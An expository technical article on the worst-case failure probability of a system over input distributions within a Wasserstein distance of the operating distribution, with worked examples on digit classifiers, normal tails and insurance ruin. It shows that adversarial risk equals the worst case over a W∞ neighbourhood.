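# Worst-case failure probability over distributions near the operating distribution, and its link to adversarial examples

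## Failure probability, nearby distributions and adversarial examples

The worst-case failure probability of a system is its highest probability of failure across all input distributions close to the expected one. Ordinary testing estimates only how often the system fails on expected inputs, which can be far lower. For example, some image classifiers fail on about one ordinary image in fifty, but fail on all of them after a small, well-chosen change to each.

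The ideas come from distributionally robust optimisation and adversarial machine learning. Distributionally robust optimisation is a branch of operations research that looks for decisions that perform well under the worst of many possible distributions. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data.

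### Failure on the expected inputs

Take a classifier that sorts images of handwritten digits for a post office. Its operating distribution, written P0, is the probability distribution of the images it will meet in use, each paired with the digit the writer meant. The failure set E contains every such pair on which the classifier's answer is wrong. The nominal failure probability is the probability that an input from P0 falls in E:

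p0 = P0(E)

E depends on the classifier, while P0 depends on the people who write the digits. Two post offices could install the same classifier and get different values of p0 because more customers at one of them put a bar through their sevens. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) call P0 the operational profile and p0 the probability of misclassification per random input. They treat reliability as depending on how users behave.

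Nobody can list the members of E for a realistic classifier, so testers estimate p0 by sampling. They draw n inputs independently from P0, count the failures k, and compute k/n. The standard error of this estimate is √(p0(1 − p0)/n). If the true failure probability is 2% and testers run 10,000 tests, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points, which is small enough for most purposes.

The failure probability is harder to estimate when the system is so reliable that k is zero. An estimate of exactly zero is not credible, but a run of tests without failures does give an upper bound. If the failure probability is p, the chance of n tests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For n = 3,000, this chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%. If p were any higher, more than 95% of such test runs would include at least one failure, so 0.1% is a 95% upper confidence bound. For other values of n,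 the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Medicine uses the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the absence of a side effect in a trial does not mean the drug is free of it, and also applies the rule to subgroups of patients. Suppose that 30 of the post office's 3,000 test images came from people who write their sevens with a bar. The classifier made no mistakes on these images either, but the upper bound on its error rate for this group rises to about 3/30, or 10%. A post office where everybody writes this way cannot rely on the 0.1% bound.

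More testing on the same distribution does not solve this problem. Three million tests without a failure would lower the bound to one in a million, but the bound would still hold only for inputs drawn from P0.

### Two reasons to leave the operating distribution

The inputs may drift without anyone intending it. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) studies a typical case, in which the batteries of parked electric cars together serve as an energy store. The operator has data on past losses from departing cars and wants a guarantee about future departures, which may follow a different distribution. A provable guarantee is extremely hard to obtain if nothing connects the two distributions, so the paper assumes that they are close in a measurable sense.

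It can be difficult to tell in advance which drifts from the training data will affect a classifier, though some cases are easy. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives two easy cases for a classifier trained on black-and-white pictures of cats and dogs: it will probably work on colour pictures, and it will certainly not recognise a fish.

Somebody may also change the inputs on purpose, picking a change that makes the system fail. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, treat such changes separately from a shift in the distribution. They estimate regions that should contain the future path of a moving system. Their nominal quantity is the probability that a new path leaves its region, and their adversarial quantity is the probability that a change of at most some size R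 can push a new path out. For a shift in the distribution of paths, they derive a further bound that holds as long as the new distribution stays within a set distance of the old one. They allow the change of at most size R to come from noise as well as from an adversary, so the mathematics depends on which changes are possible and how large they may be, not on intent.

### How far apart two distributions are

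A distance between distributions is defined using a distance between single inputs, called the ground distance. For the digit images, this could be the root mean square difference in brightness between corresponding pixels, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Each image keeps its correct label when its pixels change, assuming the changes are too small to turn a 3 into an 8.

A transport plan specifies how much probability to move from each input to every other input to turn one distribution into the other. Kuhn and colleagues compare the distributions to two piles of sand, and the plan to instructions for reshaping one pile into the other. Many plans achieve this, but some move the sand farther than necessary. The Earth mover's distance W1, also called the 1-Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance the sand can travel under any plan.

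For example, a distribution on a line with half its probability at 0 and half at 1 can be turned into one with half at 0 and half at 3 in different ways. The obvious plan leaves the half at 0 where it is and moves the other half from 1 to 3. A less efficient plan moves the half at 0 to 3 and the half at 1 to 0.

| Plan | Average distance | Root mean square distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
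| 0 stays, 1 goes to 3 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 0 goes to 3, 1 goes to 0 | 2 | 2.24 | 3 |

The two plans can also be mixed. If an amount t of probability goes from 0 to 3, the same amount must go from 1 to 0 to replace it, and the remaining ½ − t goes from 1 to 3. The average distance is 3t + t + 2(½ − t) = 1 + 2t, which is smallest at t = 0. So the obvious plan is the best, and W1 = 1.

The other columns of the table lead to two variants. W2 is the smallest root mean square distance that any plan achieves, and W∞ is the smallest value that any plan achieves for the largest distance moved. Here the obvious plan wins on both counts, which gives W2 ≈ 1.41 and W∞ = 2. In general, for an exponent q of at least 1 and a ground distance d,

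W_q(P, Q) = inf over all transport plans of (average of d(x, y)^q)^(1/q)

where x is the starting point and y the destination of each bit of probability, and "inf" (infimum) stands for the greatest lower bound, in ordinary cases just the minimum. W∞ is the limit as q grows.

W1, W2 and W∞ differ most when a small amount of probability moves a long way. If all the probability starts at 0 and one hundredth of it moves to 2, then W1 is 0.02, W2 is 0.2 and W∞ is 2. W∞ does not depend on how much probability moves the farthest, as Kuhn and colleagues point out, while W1 depends on both the amount moved and the distance. They also prove that W_q never decreases as q increases, so W1 ≤ W2 ≤ W∞ for any pair of distributions.

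### The worst case in a neighbourhood

For a radius r ≥ 0, the neighbourhood of P0 consists of all distributions whose distance from P0 is at most r. With W1 as the distance, a distribution belongs to the neighbourhood if P0 can be turned into it by moving probability mass an average distance of at most r.

Earlier work in distributionally robust optimisation mostly defined its sets of distributions by fixing a mean, a variance or similar quantities. Very different distributions can share these quantities, so such sets always include some implausible distributions. A neighbourhood partly avoids this problem because its size can be adjusted.

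The worst-case failure probability is the supremum of the failure probability over the neighbourhood:

p*(r) = sup { P(E) : W1(P, P0) ≤ r }

The supremum p* is the smallest number that P(E) never exceeds for any P in the neighbourhood. It is often a maximum, but if E excludes its boundary, P(E) may get arbitrarily close to p* without any distribution in the neighbourhood attaining it.

At radius 0 the neighbourhood contains only P0, because W1 is zero only between identical distributions, so p*(0) = p0. As the radius r grows, the neighbourhood keeps all its members and may gain others, so p*, the supremum over the neighbourhood, never falls.

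In the example on the line, suppose the system fails only at 3. Then p0 = 0, and testing on P0 will never produce a failure. But the second distribution, at W1 = 1 from P0, has half its probability at 3. The system fails half the time under it, so p*(1) is at least ½. A formula gives the exact value at any radius using only the distances from P0's inputs to the failure set.

The value of p* also depends on the choice of distance. W1 is the smallest of the three distances, so a W1 neighbourhood contains the W2 and W∞ neighbourhoods of the same radius and gives a p* at least as high. Other measures of the difference between distributions, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, do not depend on how far apart inputs are and give quite different neighbourhoods.

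In practice people rarely know P0, so they use a sample in its place. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) centres its neighbourhood on the training data. The radius therefore has to cover both sampling error and any later shift, and the protection holds only if the true distribution lies inside that neighbourhood. Control engineers also use worst-case failure probabilities. In *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026), this probability governs a safety filter that determines when a controller should switch to another policy.

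### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the system fail on it. The first were emails, although images are now the best-known kind. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the field to 2004, although many believe it began with neural networks in 2014. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few careful changes to the wording of a spam message could get it past a linear filter without making it much harder to read. Spammers misspelled suspicious words and added harmless ones.

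Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered adversarial examples in deep neural networks and named them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started from an image that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that would make the network assign a chosen wrong label. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser. For every network and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye.

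One of their experiments, on handwritten digits, shows the gap between the nominal and the worst case. They trained three small networks, two with different layer sizes on one half of the training images and a third on the other half. All three had a test error of about 2%. They then altered the test images in two ways, by roughly the same amount.

| Network | Unchanged test images | Random noise of size 0.06 | Chosen changes of size about 0.06 |
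|---|---|---|---|
| A, trained on the first half | 2% | 2.2% | 100% |
| B, other layer sizes, first half | 2.1% | 2.6% | 100% |
| C, same layer sizes as A, second half | 2.1% | 2.4% | 100% |

The size here is the root mean square change per pixel, so it can serve as the ground distance. With the test set as P0, the transport plan that takes each image to its altered version moves images an average distance of about 0.06, so the altered images form a distribution within about that W1 distance of P0. At this radius, p* is therefore 100%, compared with a p0 of 2%. The noisy images are about equally close to the originals but hardly raise the error, so testing with random noise would not have revealed the problem.

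The changes that Szegedy and colleagues computed for one network also caused errors in others. Images altered to defeat network A produced an error rate of 26.2% in B and 5.9% in C. Enlarging the same changes to a size of 0.1 raised these rates to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size caused an error rate of less than 3%. An attacker can therefore do some damage to a network without having access to it.

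Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie close to virtually every test case but are so improbable under the operating distribution that they hardly ever turn up in a test set. This would explain how a network can do very well on the test set despite having so many failures nearby, but they offered it only as a possibility and said that they did not know how often such inputs occur. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed adversarial examples mainly to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks, and used this account to derive a fast way to produce them.

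We can turn single adversarial examples into a probability by fixing a maximum perturbation size ε and inflating the failure set E to include every input within distance ε of it. The adversarial risk is the probability that an input from P0 lies in this inflated failure set, meaning that a change of at most ε can make it a failure. It equals the worst-case failure probability over distributions within W∞ distance ε of P0.

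A successful attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case failure probability because it finds one bad distribution. Failing to find one proves very little, since a better attack may succeed. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of certified models, describes how adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) stopped single-step attacks, and how researchers responded with multi-step attacks and later broke the next defence too. An upper bound, called a certificate, requires a proof that covers every distribution in the neighbourhood.

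## How the worst-case failure probability is calculated

If we know how far each input lies from the failure set, we can calculate p* exactly without searching the neighbourhood. Blanchet and Murthy (2016) proved the formula in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* for a general class of inputs, including single points and random paths through time. Gao and Kleywegt published a very similar result a few days later.

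From here on, let δ be the radius, since r will denote a different distance later. Let d(x, E) be the distance from an input x to the nearest member of the failure set E, which is zero if x already fails. For a labelled image, d(x, E) is the size of the smallest change to the pixels that makes the classifier wrong.

### Moving the nearest inputs first

Suppose a system meets 100 equally likely inputs. It fails on one of them, four are at distance 0.1 from failure, five at 0.2, and the other ninety at 1 or more. The nominal failure probability is 1%. An adversary may rearrange this distribution within a W1 distance of 0.01 to cause as many failures as possible.

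W1 is an average distance, so the adversary's transport budget of 0.01 limits how far the inputs move on average. Each input has probability 0.01, so moving one by a distance of 0.1 uses 0.001 of the budget. Every input moved into E adds one percentage point to the failure probability, regardless of distance, so the adversary should move the inputs closest to E first.

| Inputs | Number moved | Cost | Failure probability so far |
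|---|---|---|---|
| Already failing | none | 0 | 1% |
| At distance 0.1 | 4 of 4 | 0.004 | 5% |
| At distance 0.2 | 3 of 5 | 0.006 | 8% |
| At distance 1 or more | 0 of 90 | 0 | 8% |

The budget allows seven moves, and p* is 8%. An adversary who used the same budget on an input at distance 1 would have added only one failure.

Computer scientists know this as the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with divisible goods. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2021) shows that p* always takes this form when there are finitely many inputs, and that the greedy method solves it by moving inputs in increasing order of distance until the budget is gone. The adversary may move only part of an input's probability. With a budget of 0.011, the adversary would also move half the probability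 of a fourth input at distance 0.2, and p* would be 8.5%.

For small budgets, Ho-Nguyen and Wright obtain an even simpler expression. If η is the distance to failure of the nearest input that does not yet fail, then

p* = p0 + δ/η

as long as the budget is too small to move any of the remaining inputs completely. In the example η is 0.1, so a radius of only 0.001 is enough to double the failure probability from 1% to 2%. Two classifiers with the same p0 can therefore have very different worst cases at the same small radius, and the one whose nearest correct input lies farther from failure does better.

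The same calculation can convert a tolerable failure probability into a tolerable radius. To raise the failure probability to some level ρ, the adversary has to move the nearest fraction ρ of the inputs (counting those that already fail) into failure, which shifts the distribution by ρ times their average distance to failure. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that p* stays at or below ρ exactly when δ is no larger than this product. In the example, the nearest 5% of inputs have an average distance of 0.08, so keeping p* at or below 5% allows a radius of up to 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004. In finance, this kind of average over the worst fraction of outcomes is called the conditional value-at-risk.

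### The inflated failure set

The same reasoning applies to continuous distributions and the other transport distances. In a W_q neighbourhood of radius δ, each unit of probability that the adversary moves a distance u adds u^q to a total that cannot exceed δ^q.

The failure probability P(E) is the total probability that the transport plan places in the failure set E. Moving a unit of probability from x into E has a transport cost of at least d(x, E)^q, which the adversary achieves by sending it to the nearest failure. Moving probability to a point outside E adds to the cost without increasing P(E). Each unit that reaches E counts equally, so the adversary does best by moving probability from the inputs closest to E first.

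So there is a cut-off distance u*. Inputs nearer to failure than u* move and inputs farther away stay where they are. The budget determines the cut-off:

E0[d(X, E)^q ; d(X, E) ≤ u*] = δ^q

Here E0 is the average over inputs X from P0, and the condition after the semicolon means that inputs beyond u* count as zero. Once u* is known, the worst-case failure probability is

p* = P0(d(X, E) ≤ u*)

The worst-case failure probability is the ordinary probability, under P0, of the failure set E inflated by u*. The formula no longer contains the worst distribution. That distribution is P0 with all the probability near E moved to the edge of E, which leaves a gap around the set.

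The cut-off u* is usually much larger than δ, because δ limits the average move over all the probability, and most of the probability does not move. W∞ instead limits each move separately, so u* = δ. This follows from a result that Kuhn and colleagues give for W∞ neighbourhoods.

A tester can draw a sample of n inputs from P0, calculate d(x, E) for each, and sort the distances. The tester then adds up d(x, E)^q / n, starting with the smallest distance, until the total reaches δ^q. Blanchet and Murthy suggest this sampling approach for cases where the left side of the budget equation has no closed form. How hard the distances are to find depends on the system. For a two-class linear classifier and Euclidean distance, d(x, E) is the score of the correct class divided by the length of the weight vector, or zero if the score is negative. Nobody has a comparable formula for neural networks.

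### Why no other plan does better

The greedy plan shows that the adversary can reach p*. To show that no distribution in the neighbourhood has a higher failure probability, we replace the fixed budget with a penalty of λ per unit of transport cost. The adversary then maximises the probability that ends up in E minus the total penalty. Moving an input x into E contributes 1 − λ d(x, E)^q per unit of probability, so the adversary moves x only if this is positive. The maximum is therefore the average of max(0, 1 − λ d(X, E)^q).

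Any plan that respects the original budget would pay at most λδ^q. Its failure probability is its net earnings plus what it pays, so for every P in the neighbourhood and every λ ≥ 0,

P(E) ≤ λδ^q + E0[max(0, 1 − λ d(X, E)^q)]

The theorem of Blanchet and Murthy says that the best of these upper bounds is exact:

p* = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λδ^q + E0[max(0, 1 − λ d(X, E)^q)] }

The right side is the dual problem. It replaces a search over all nearby distributions with a search over one number, and the only distribution it involves is P0.

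If u* is positive and the budget equation holds, the two sides are equal. To see this, let λ = 1/u*^q, so that the penalty for moving an input a distance u* equals the gain of 1 from making it fail. Inputs farther than u* from E then contribute nothing to the average, which equals P0(d(X, E) ≤ u*) − λ E0[d(X, E)^q ; d(X, E) ≤ u*]. By the budget equation, the subtracted term is λδ^q. It cancels the first term of the dual and leaves P0(d(X, E) ≤ u*), the failure probability that the greedy plan achieves.

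In the example with 100 inputs, the cut-off is 0.2, so the best multiplier should be 1/0.2 = 5. With this multiplier, the budget term is 5 × 0.01 = 5%. The failing input contributes 1% to the average, the four inputs at distance 0.1 contribute 4% × (1 − 0.5) = 2%, and the rest contribute nothing. The total is 8%, as before. Other multipliers give valid but weaker bounds.

| Price λ | Budget term λδ | Average of max(0, 1 − λd) | Upper bound on p* |
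|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 1% | 8.6% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 11% |

A rough guess at λ therefore still gives a valid bound, though it may be too cautious. The best λ is also the rate at which p* grows with the budget. In the example, another 0.001 of budget would add 5 × 0.001, or half a percentage point, to p*, which matches the half input that the greedy method would move. This rate falls as the budget grows, because the adversary has to move inputs from farther away.

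### Open boundaries, ties and certain failure

Blanchet and Murthy assume that E is closed, which means that it includes its boundary. A system that fails at readings of 4 or above has a closed failure set, and one that fails only above 4 does not. At a positive radius, p* is the same in both cases because the adversary can push an input from the boundary into E with a negligible change. At radius 0 the adversary cannot move inputs at all, so if E excluded its boundary, the formula would wrongly count any probability exactly on the boundary as failing.

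Ties at the cut-off matter more, because the budget may be too small to move all the tied inputs. In the example, five inputs lie exactly at the cut-off of 0.2, and the remaining budget is enough to move only three. The inflated failure set contains all five, so its probability is 10%, above the true p* of 8%. Blanchet and Murthy correct for this by letting the adversary move only a share of the probability at the cut-off. The share is the remaining budget divided by the budget needed to move all the probability there, or 0.006/0.010 = 0.6. The corrected value is 5% + 0.6 × 5% = 8%. If the distance to failure varies continuously, as in the next example, no probability lies exactly at u* and no correction is needed.

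Finally, the radius δ may be large enough to move every input to its nearest failure. This happens when δ^q is at least E0[d(X, E)^q], the mean of the q-th power of the distance from an input to its nearest failure. Then p* = 1, and the dual reaches its minimum at λ = 0. For the digit networks that Szegedy and colleagues attacked, p* was 1 at a radius of about 0.06. The system with 100 inputs would need a W1 radius of at least 0.914.

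### One input distribution, three distances

Consider a system whose input is a single number with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and which fails when the input is 4 or more. The nominal failure probability is about 0.0032%, or one in 32,000. An input x below 4 is at distance 4 − x from failure. The worst-case failure probability for a radius of 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation, is the highest failure probability among distributions within that radius of the nominal one.

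With W∞, every input may move by up to 0.1, so the inflated failure set starts at 3.9. p* is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 3.9, which is 0.0048%.

For the other two distances, let a = 4 − u* be the point where the inflated failure set starts, Q(a) the probability that a standard normal input exceeds a, and φ(a) the normal density at a. Working out the integrals in the budget equation, and dropping tiny terms from beyond 4, gives

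W1: 4Q(a) − φ(a) = 0.1

W2: 17Q(a) − (8 − a)φ(a) = 0.01

The solutions are a ≈ 1.63 for W1 and a ≈ 2.48 for W2.

| Distance, radius 0.1 | Cut-off u* | Inflated failure set | p* | Multiple of p0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W∞ | 0.1 | 3.9 and above | 0.0048% | 1.5 |
| W2 | 1.52 | 2.48 and above | 0.66% | about 200 |
| W1 | 2.37 | 1.63 and above | 5.1% | about 1,600 |

The order arises because a larger q restricts long moves more tightly. An input at 2 must move a distance of 2 to cause a failure. Under W1, moving a fraction p of the probability that far adds 2p to the distance between the distributions, which is limited to 0.1, so up to 5% of the total probability can move. Under W2, the same move adds 2²p = 4p to the squared distance, which is limited to 0.1² = 0.01, so up to 0.25% can move. Under W∞, no probability can move farther than 0.1. In general, at most a fraction (δ/u)^q can move a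 distance u, and when u is larger than δ this fraction shrinks as q grows.

If a miscalibrated sensor adds 0.1 to every reading, the new distribution is at distance 0.1 from the old one under all three measures, and the failure probability becomes 0.0048%. This is the worst case for W∞ at that radius. W1 and W2 also allow faults that change a few readings a lot and leave most of them alone, which can make failure hundreds of times more likely at the same radius.

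### Failures far out in the tail

Engineers usually lower a failure probability by adding a safety margin, which moves the failure set farther from ordinary inputs. Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026) study how this affects the worst-case failure probability in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*. They take a standard normal distribution in any number of dimensions and a closed, convex failure set whose nearest point is at distance r from the origin, where the density is highest. They let r grow while keeping the W2 radius δ fixed.

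The nominal failure probability falls extremely fast, roughly like e^(−r²/2). The worst-case failure probability falls no faster than about δ²/r². (They also develop a sampling algorithm to estimate it.)

Their proof of this lower bound is short. The budget equation says that the average of d(X, E)² over the inputs within u* equals δ². None of these squared distances exceeds u*², and the inputs concerned have total probability p*. Hence δ² ≤ u*² p*, or

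p* ≥ δ²/u*²

The last step is to show that u* is less than r. If u* were as large as r, the inflated failure set would reach the origin and contain a large share of ordinary inputs. Moving those inputs would use about r² per unit of probability, far more than the fixed budget allows when r is large. So u* is less than r, and p* is at least δ²/r².

For a single normal input that fails at r or above, solving the budget equation with δ = 0.1 shows how much the two probabilities differ.

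| Failure starts at r | p0 | p* (W2, radius 0.1) | δ²/r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.66% | 0.063% |
| 6 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.13% | 0.028% |
| 8 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.050% | 0.016% |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.025% | 0.010% |

Moving the threshold from 4 to 10 standard deviations divides p0 by about 4 × 10¹⁸ and p* by only 26.

A simple fault can also raise the failure probability far above p0, without the worst distribution's seemingly contrived shift of inputs from around 3.5 standard deviations to exactly 10. Suppose a fault replaces one reading in 10,000, chosen at random, with a reading of 10. Moving 1/10,000 of the readings a distance of about 10 gives a mean squared distance of about 10²/10,000 = 0.01, which is δ² for a radius of 0.1. The faulty distribution therefore lies at a W2 distance of about 0.1 from the original, and it fails once in 10,000 inputs, although p0 is 8 × 10⁻²⁴.

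A very small failure probability is thus mostly a claim about the tail of P0, and it is only as reliable as the evidence for that tail. The system that fails at 6 has a p0 of one in a billion. Suppose its builders want to claim only that it fails less than once in a million inputs, for every distribution in a W2 neighbourhood. By the budget equation, the neighbourhood's radius can be at most about 0.0011 standard deviations. Estimating just the mean of the inputs with a standard error that small takes nearly 900,000 observations, and the mean gives no information about rare faults.

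This conclusion depends on measuring distance with W2. In a W∞ neighbourhood of radius 0.1, the system that fails at 10 has a p* of about 2 × 10⁻²³, less than three times its p0. A tiny nominal probability can stay tiny when all inputs drift slightly, but not when there is a small chance of a large error, which W2 allows.

### Ruin of an insurance company

Blanchet and Murthy used their formula to calculate how likely an insurer is to go bankrupt. The insurer starts with some capital, collects premiums at a steady rate and pays claims that arrive at random times. It is ruined if its reserve falls to zero within a fixed period. Exact ruin probabilities are hard to compute even in this simple model, and for unusual risks such as extreme weather, the insurer may not have enough data to know the distribution of claim sizes. A common approach is to replace the claims with Brownian motion, a continuous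 random path, and match its mean and variance to the data. Blanchet's *Optimal Transport in Risk Analysis* describes this kind of approximation as a trade-off between accuracy and ease of calculation.

The Brownian model that stands in for the reserve cannot reproduce the sudden drop caused by a large claim, because Brownian paths never jump. Blanchet and Murthy therefore take this model as P0 and calculate the worst-case ruin probability over a neighbourhood that should contain the real claims process. The Kullback-Leibler divergence cannot define this neighbourhood, because it is infinite between a process with jumps and one without.

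Each input here is a whole path of the reserve, and E is the set of paths that reach zero. The ground distance is roughly the largest gap between two paths, with some allowance for differences in timing. The distance from a surviving path to E is the path's lowest reserve. Inflating E by u* therefore has the same effect as reducing the initial capital by u*, so the worst-case ruin probability is the Brownian ruin probability with that reduced capital.

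In the numerical example, claims arrive at a rate of one per unit of time over 100 units, and premiums exceed expected claims by 10%. Claim sizes follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution in which a claim exceeds x with probability x^(−2.2), so about one in 160 exceeds 10. The mean, the variance and a W2 radius large enough to contain the real process with high probability are all estimated from a sample of claims, the only data used. The last column compares the result with an approximation to the true ruin probability that becomes exact as capital grows.

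| Initial capital | Ruin probability, Brownian model | Reduced capital | Worst-case ruin probability | Worst case ÷ approximate true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.2% | 28.2 | 22.9% | 14.7 |
| 100 | 0.043% | 50.8 | 4.9% | 12.3 |
| 150 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 62.8 | 1.8% | 10.7 |
| 200 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 69.4 | 1.0% | 10.8 |
| 250 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 74.3 | 0.65% | 11.0 |

At a capital of 200, the Brownian model underestimates the risk of ruin by a factor of almost 20 million. The worst-case probability overestimates it by a factor of 11, which is cautious but usable. As capital rises from 100 to 250, the Brownian probability falls by a factor of about 600 billion, the worst-case probability by a factor of 7.5, and the approximate true probability by a factor of about 7.

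Some of this agreement is due to the choice of claims. The worst-case probability over a W2 neighbourhood falls roughly as the inverse square of the distance to failure, and the tail of the Pareto claims used here falls at a similar rate, as the inverse power of 2.2. If the tail fell exponentially instead, the true ruin probability would fall much faster than the worst case, and at a fixed radius the ratio of the worst case to the true probability would grow without limit as capital increased.

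To keep the probability of ruin below 1%, the insurer needs capital of about 60 under the Brownian model and about 200 in the worst case. Insurers facing uncertain risks already tend to raise premiums or capital by a factor of 3 or 4, which the actuarial literature calls the "hysteria factor", and the calculation gives a similar increase from data. It also shows that higher premiums cannot replace initial capital, since a few large claims can ruin the insurer before the premiums build up.

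## Adversarial examples as a worst case over distributions

An attack on a classifier changes one input at a time, while p* is a maximum over whole distributions. The adversarial risk nevertheless equals p* over a W∞ neighbourhood, and the proof is short. Let E_ε be the failure set inflated by ε (every input that has a failure within distance ε), and write AR(ε) for the adversarial risk P0(E_ε). The claim is

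AR(ε) = sup { P(E) : W∞(P, P0) ≤ ε }

### From attacks to distributions and back

An attack is a rule f that replaces each input x with an input f(x) at most ε away. If X comes from P0, the system under attack receives f(X), which has some distribution P. The rule defines a transport plan from P0 to P that moves no input farther than ε, so W∞(P, P0) ≤ ε. If the attacker sends every input in E_ε to a failure at most ε away and leaves the other inputs unchanged, the system fails exactly when X is in E_ε. Then P(E) = AR(ε), so the supremum is at least AR(ε).

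For the other direction, suppose P is within W∞ distance ε of P0. Then some transport plan turns P0 into P without moving any probability farther than ε. Let X be a starting point and Y its destination, drawn from this plan, so that X has distribution P0 and Y has distribution P. Whenever Y is a failure, X is within ε of a failure and so belongs to E_ε. Hence P(E), the probability that Y is a failure, is at most AR(ε).

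W∞ is an infimum over plans, so its definition only guarantees plans whose largest move is as close to ε as we like. In *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, Pydi and Jog (2019) use a compactness argument to show that some plan moves nothing farther than ε. They take a sequence of plans whose largest moves approach ε and show that a subsequence converges to such a plan.

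A transport plan can also split the probability at one input among several destinations, which a fixed rule cannot do. If P0 puts all its probability at 0, and P puts half at −ε and half at ε, no fixed rule turns P0 into P, but an attacker who tosses a coin for each input can. Pydi and Jog therefore allow random attacks, so that every distribution in the neighbourhood corresponds to some attacker. Randomness does not increase the adversarial risk, because if any allowed destination causes a failure, the attacker can always choose that one.

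In the earlier example with 100 inputs, the adversarial risk is 1% for any ε below 0.1. It rises to 5% at ε = 0.1, when four more inputs are within ε of a failure, and to 10% at ε = 0.2, when another five are. It then stays at 10% until ε is at least 1. A W∞ adversary achieves the same failure probability at each radius.

The equality also holds when failures differ in severity. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the worst average loss over a W∞ neighbourhood equals the average under P0 of the largest loss within distance ε of each input. They assume the attacker can pick the worst nearby input by a measurable rule, which excludes some pathological cases. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) gives another proof for losses that are continuous or take only finitely many values, such as a loss that records only success or failure.

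### Failure sets whose inflated version has no probability

The proof assumed that P0(E_ε) is defined, but only measurable sets have probabilities. These are usually the Borel sets, which are the sets obtained from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) shows that for every ε > 0 there is a Borel set whose inflated version is not Borel. A system with such a failure set has a nominal failure probability, but its adversarial risk is undefined unless P0 is extended to more sets.

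Staib and Jegelka, and also Tu and colleagues, published versions of the W∞ equality before Pydi and Jog. According to Pydi and Jog, both earlier proofs implicitly assume that a measurable rule can always pick the worst nearby input, which is false in general.

The 2022 paper closes the gap by showing that AR(ε) has a definite value for every Borel failure set in any complete, separable metric space (a very broad class that includes Euclidean space). Inflating a Borel set in such a space may produce a set that is not Borel, but P0 still extends to it in only one way. Pydi and Jog also show that some measurable rule moves every input in E_ε into E without moving any input farther than ε. The supremum over the W∞ neighbourhood is therefore a maximum that a deterministic attacker can reach.

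Another way to ensure measurability is to define the inflated set by distance, as all x with d(x, E) ≤ ε. This set is always closed and hence measurable, but it can be slightly too large. Suppose a system fails only at readings above 4, and every reading is exactly 3.9. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can raise a reading to 4 but no further, so the adversarial risk is zero. But the distance from 3.9 to the failure set is 0.1, so the definition by distance gives a risk of 100%. A W1 adversary of radius 0.1 can get arbitrarily close to 100% by leaving a small fraction of the probability in place and moving the rest slightly farther than 0.1.

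These problems rarely affect a real classifier. The two ways of inflating E give the same risk if the inputs have a probability density or if E is closed. E is closed for a neural network that computes continuous scores, provided ties count as errors. The problems never arise for digital images, because there are only finitely many of them at a given size.

### Labels stay with their inputs

An attacker who alters the pixels of a handwritten 3 does not change which digit the writer meant, so probability may move between images but not between labels.

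Ho-Nguyen and Wright keep labels fixed by making the ground distance infinite between two inputs with different labels. Pydi and Jog give the attacker a separate rule for altering each digit, one for 3s, another for 8s and so on, and the share of each digit in the post stays the same. For W∞ the two approaches are equivalent.

If changing a label had a finite cost, p* would also count failures caused by relabelling. Suppose the adversary in the example with 100 inputs could relabel any of them at a cost of 0.05. Relabelling a correctly classified input makes the classifier's answer wrong, so every input would be within 0.05 of failure. A W1 budget of 0.01 would then allow 20 new failures, and p* would be 21% instead of 8%. Making the classifier more robust to altered images could not lower this number. A distance that allows relabelling might be useful for studying label errors in a test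 set, but it does not describe an attack on the images.

With only two labels, the adversarial risk has a simple form. Let A be the set of inputs that the classifier labels 1 and Aᶜ the set that it labels 0. Let F0 and F1 be the distributions of the inputs whose correct labels are 0 and 1, and π0 and π1 the shares of the two labels. Then

AR(ε) = π0 F0(A_ε) + π1 F1((Aᶜ)_ε)

where the subscript ε again means inflation by ε. Both inflated sets contain the inputs close to the decision boundary, so an input there counts as a failure whichever label it has.

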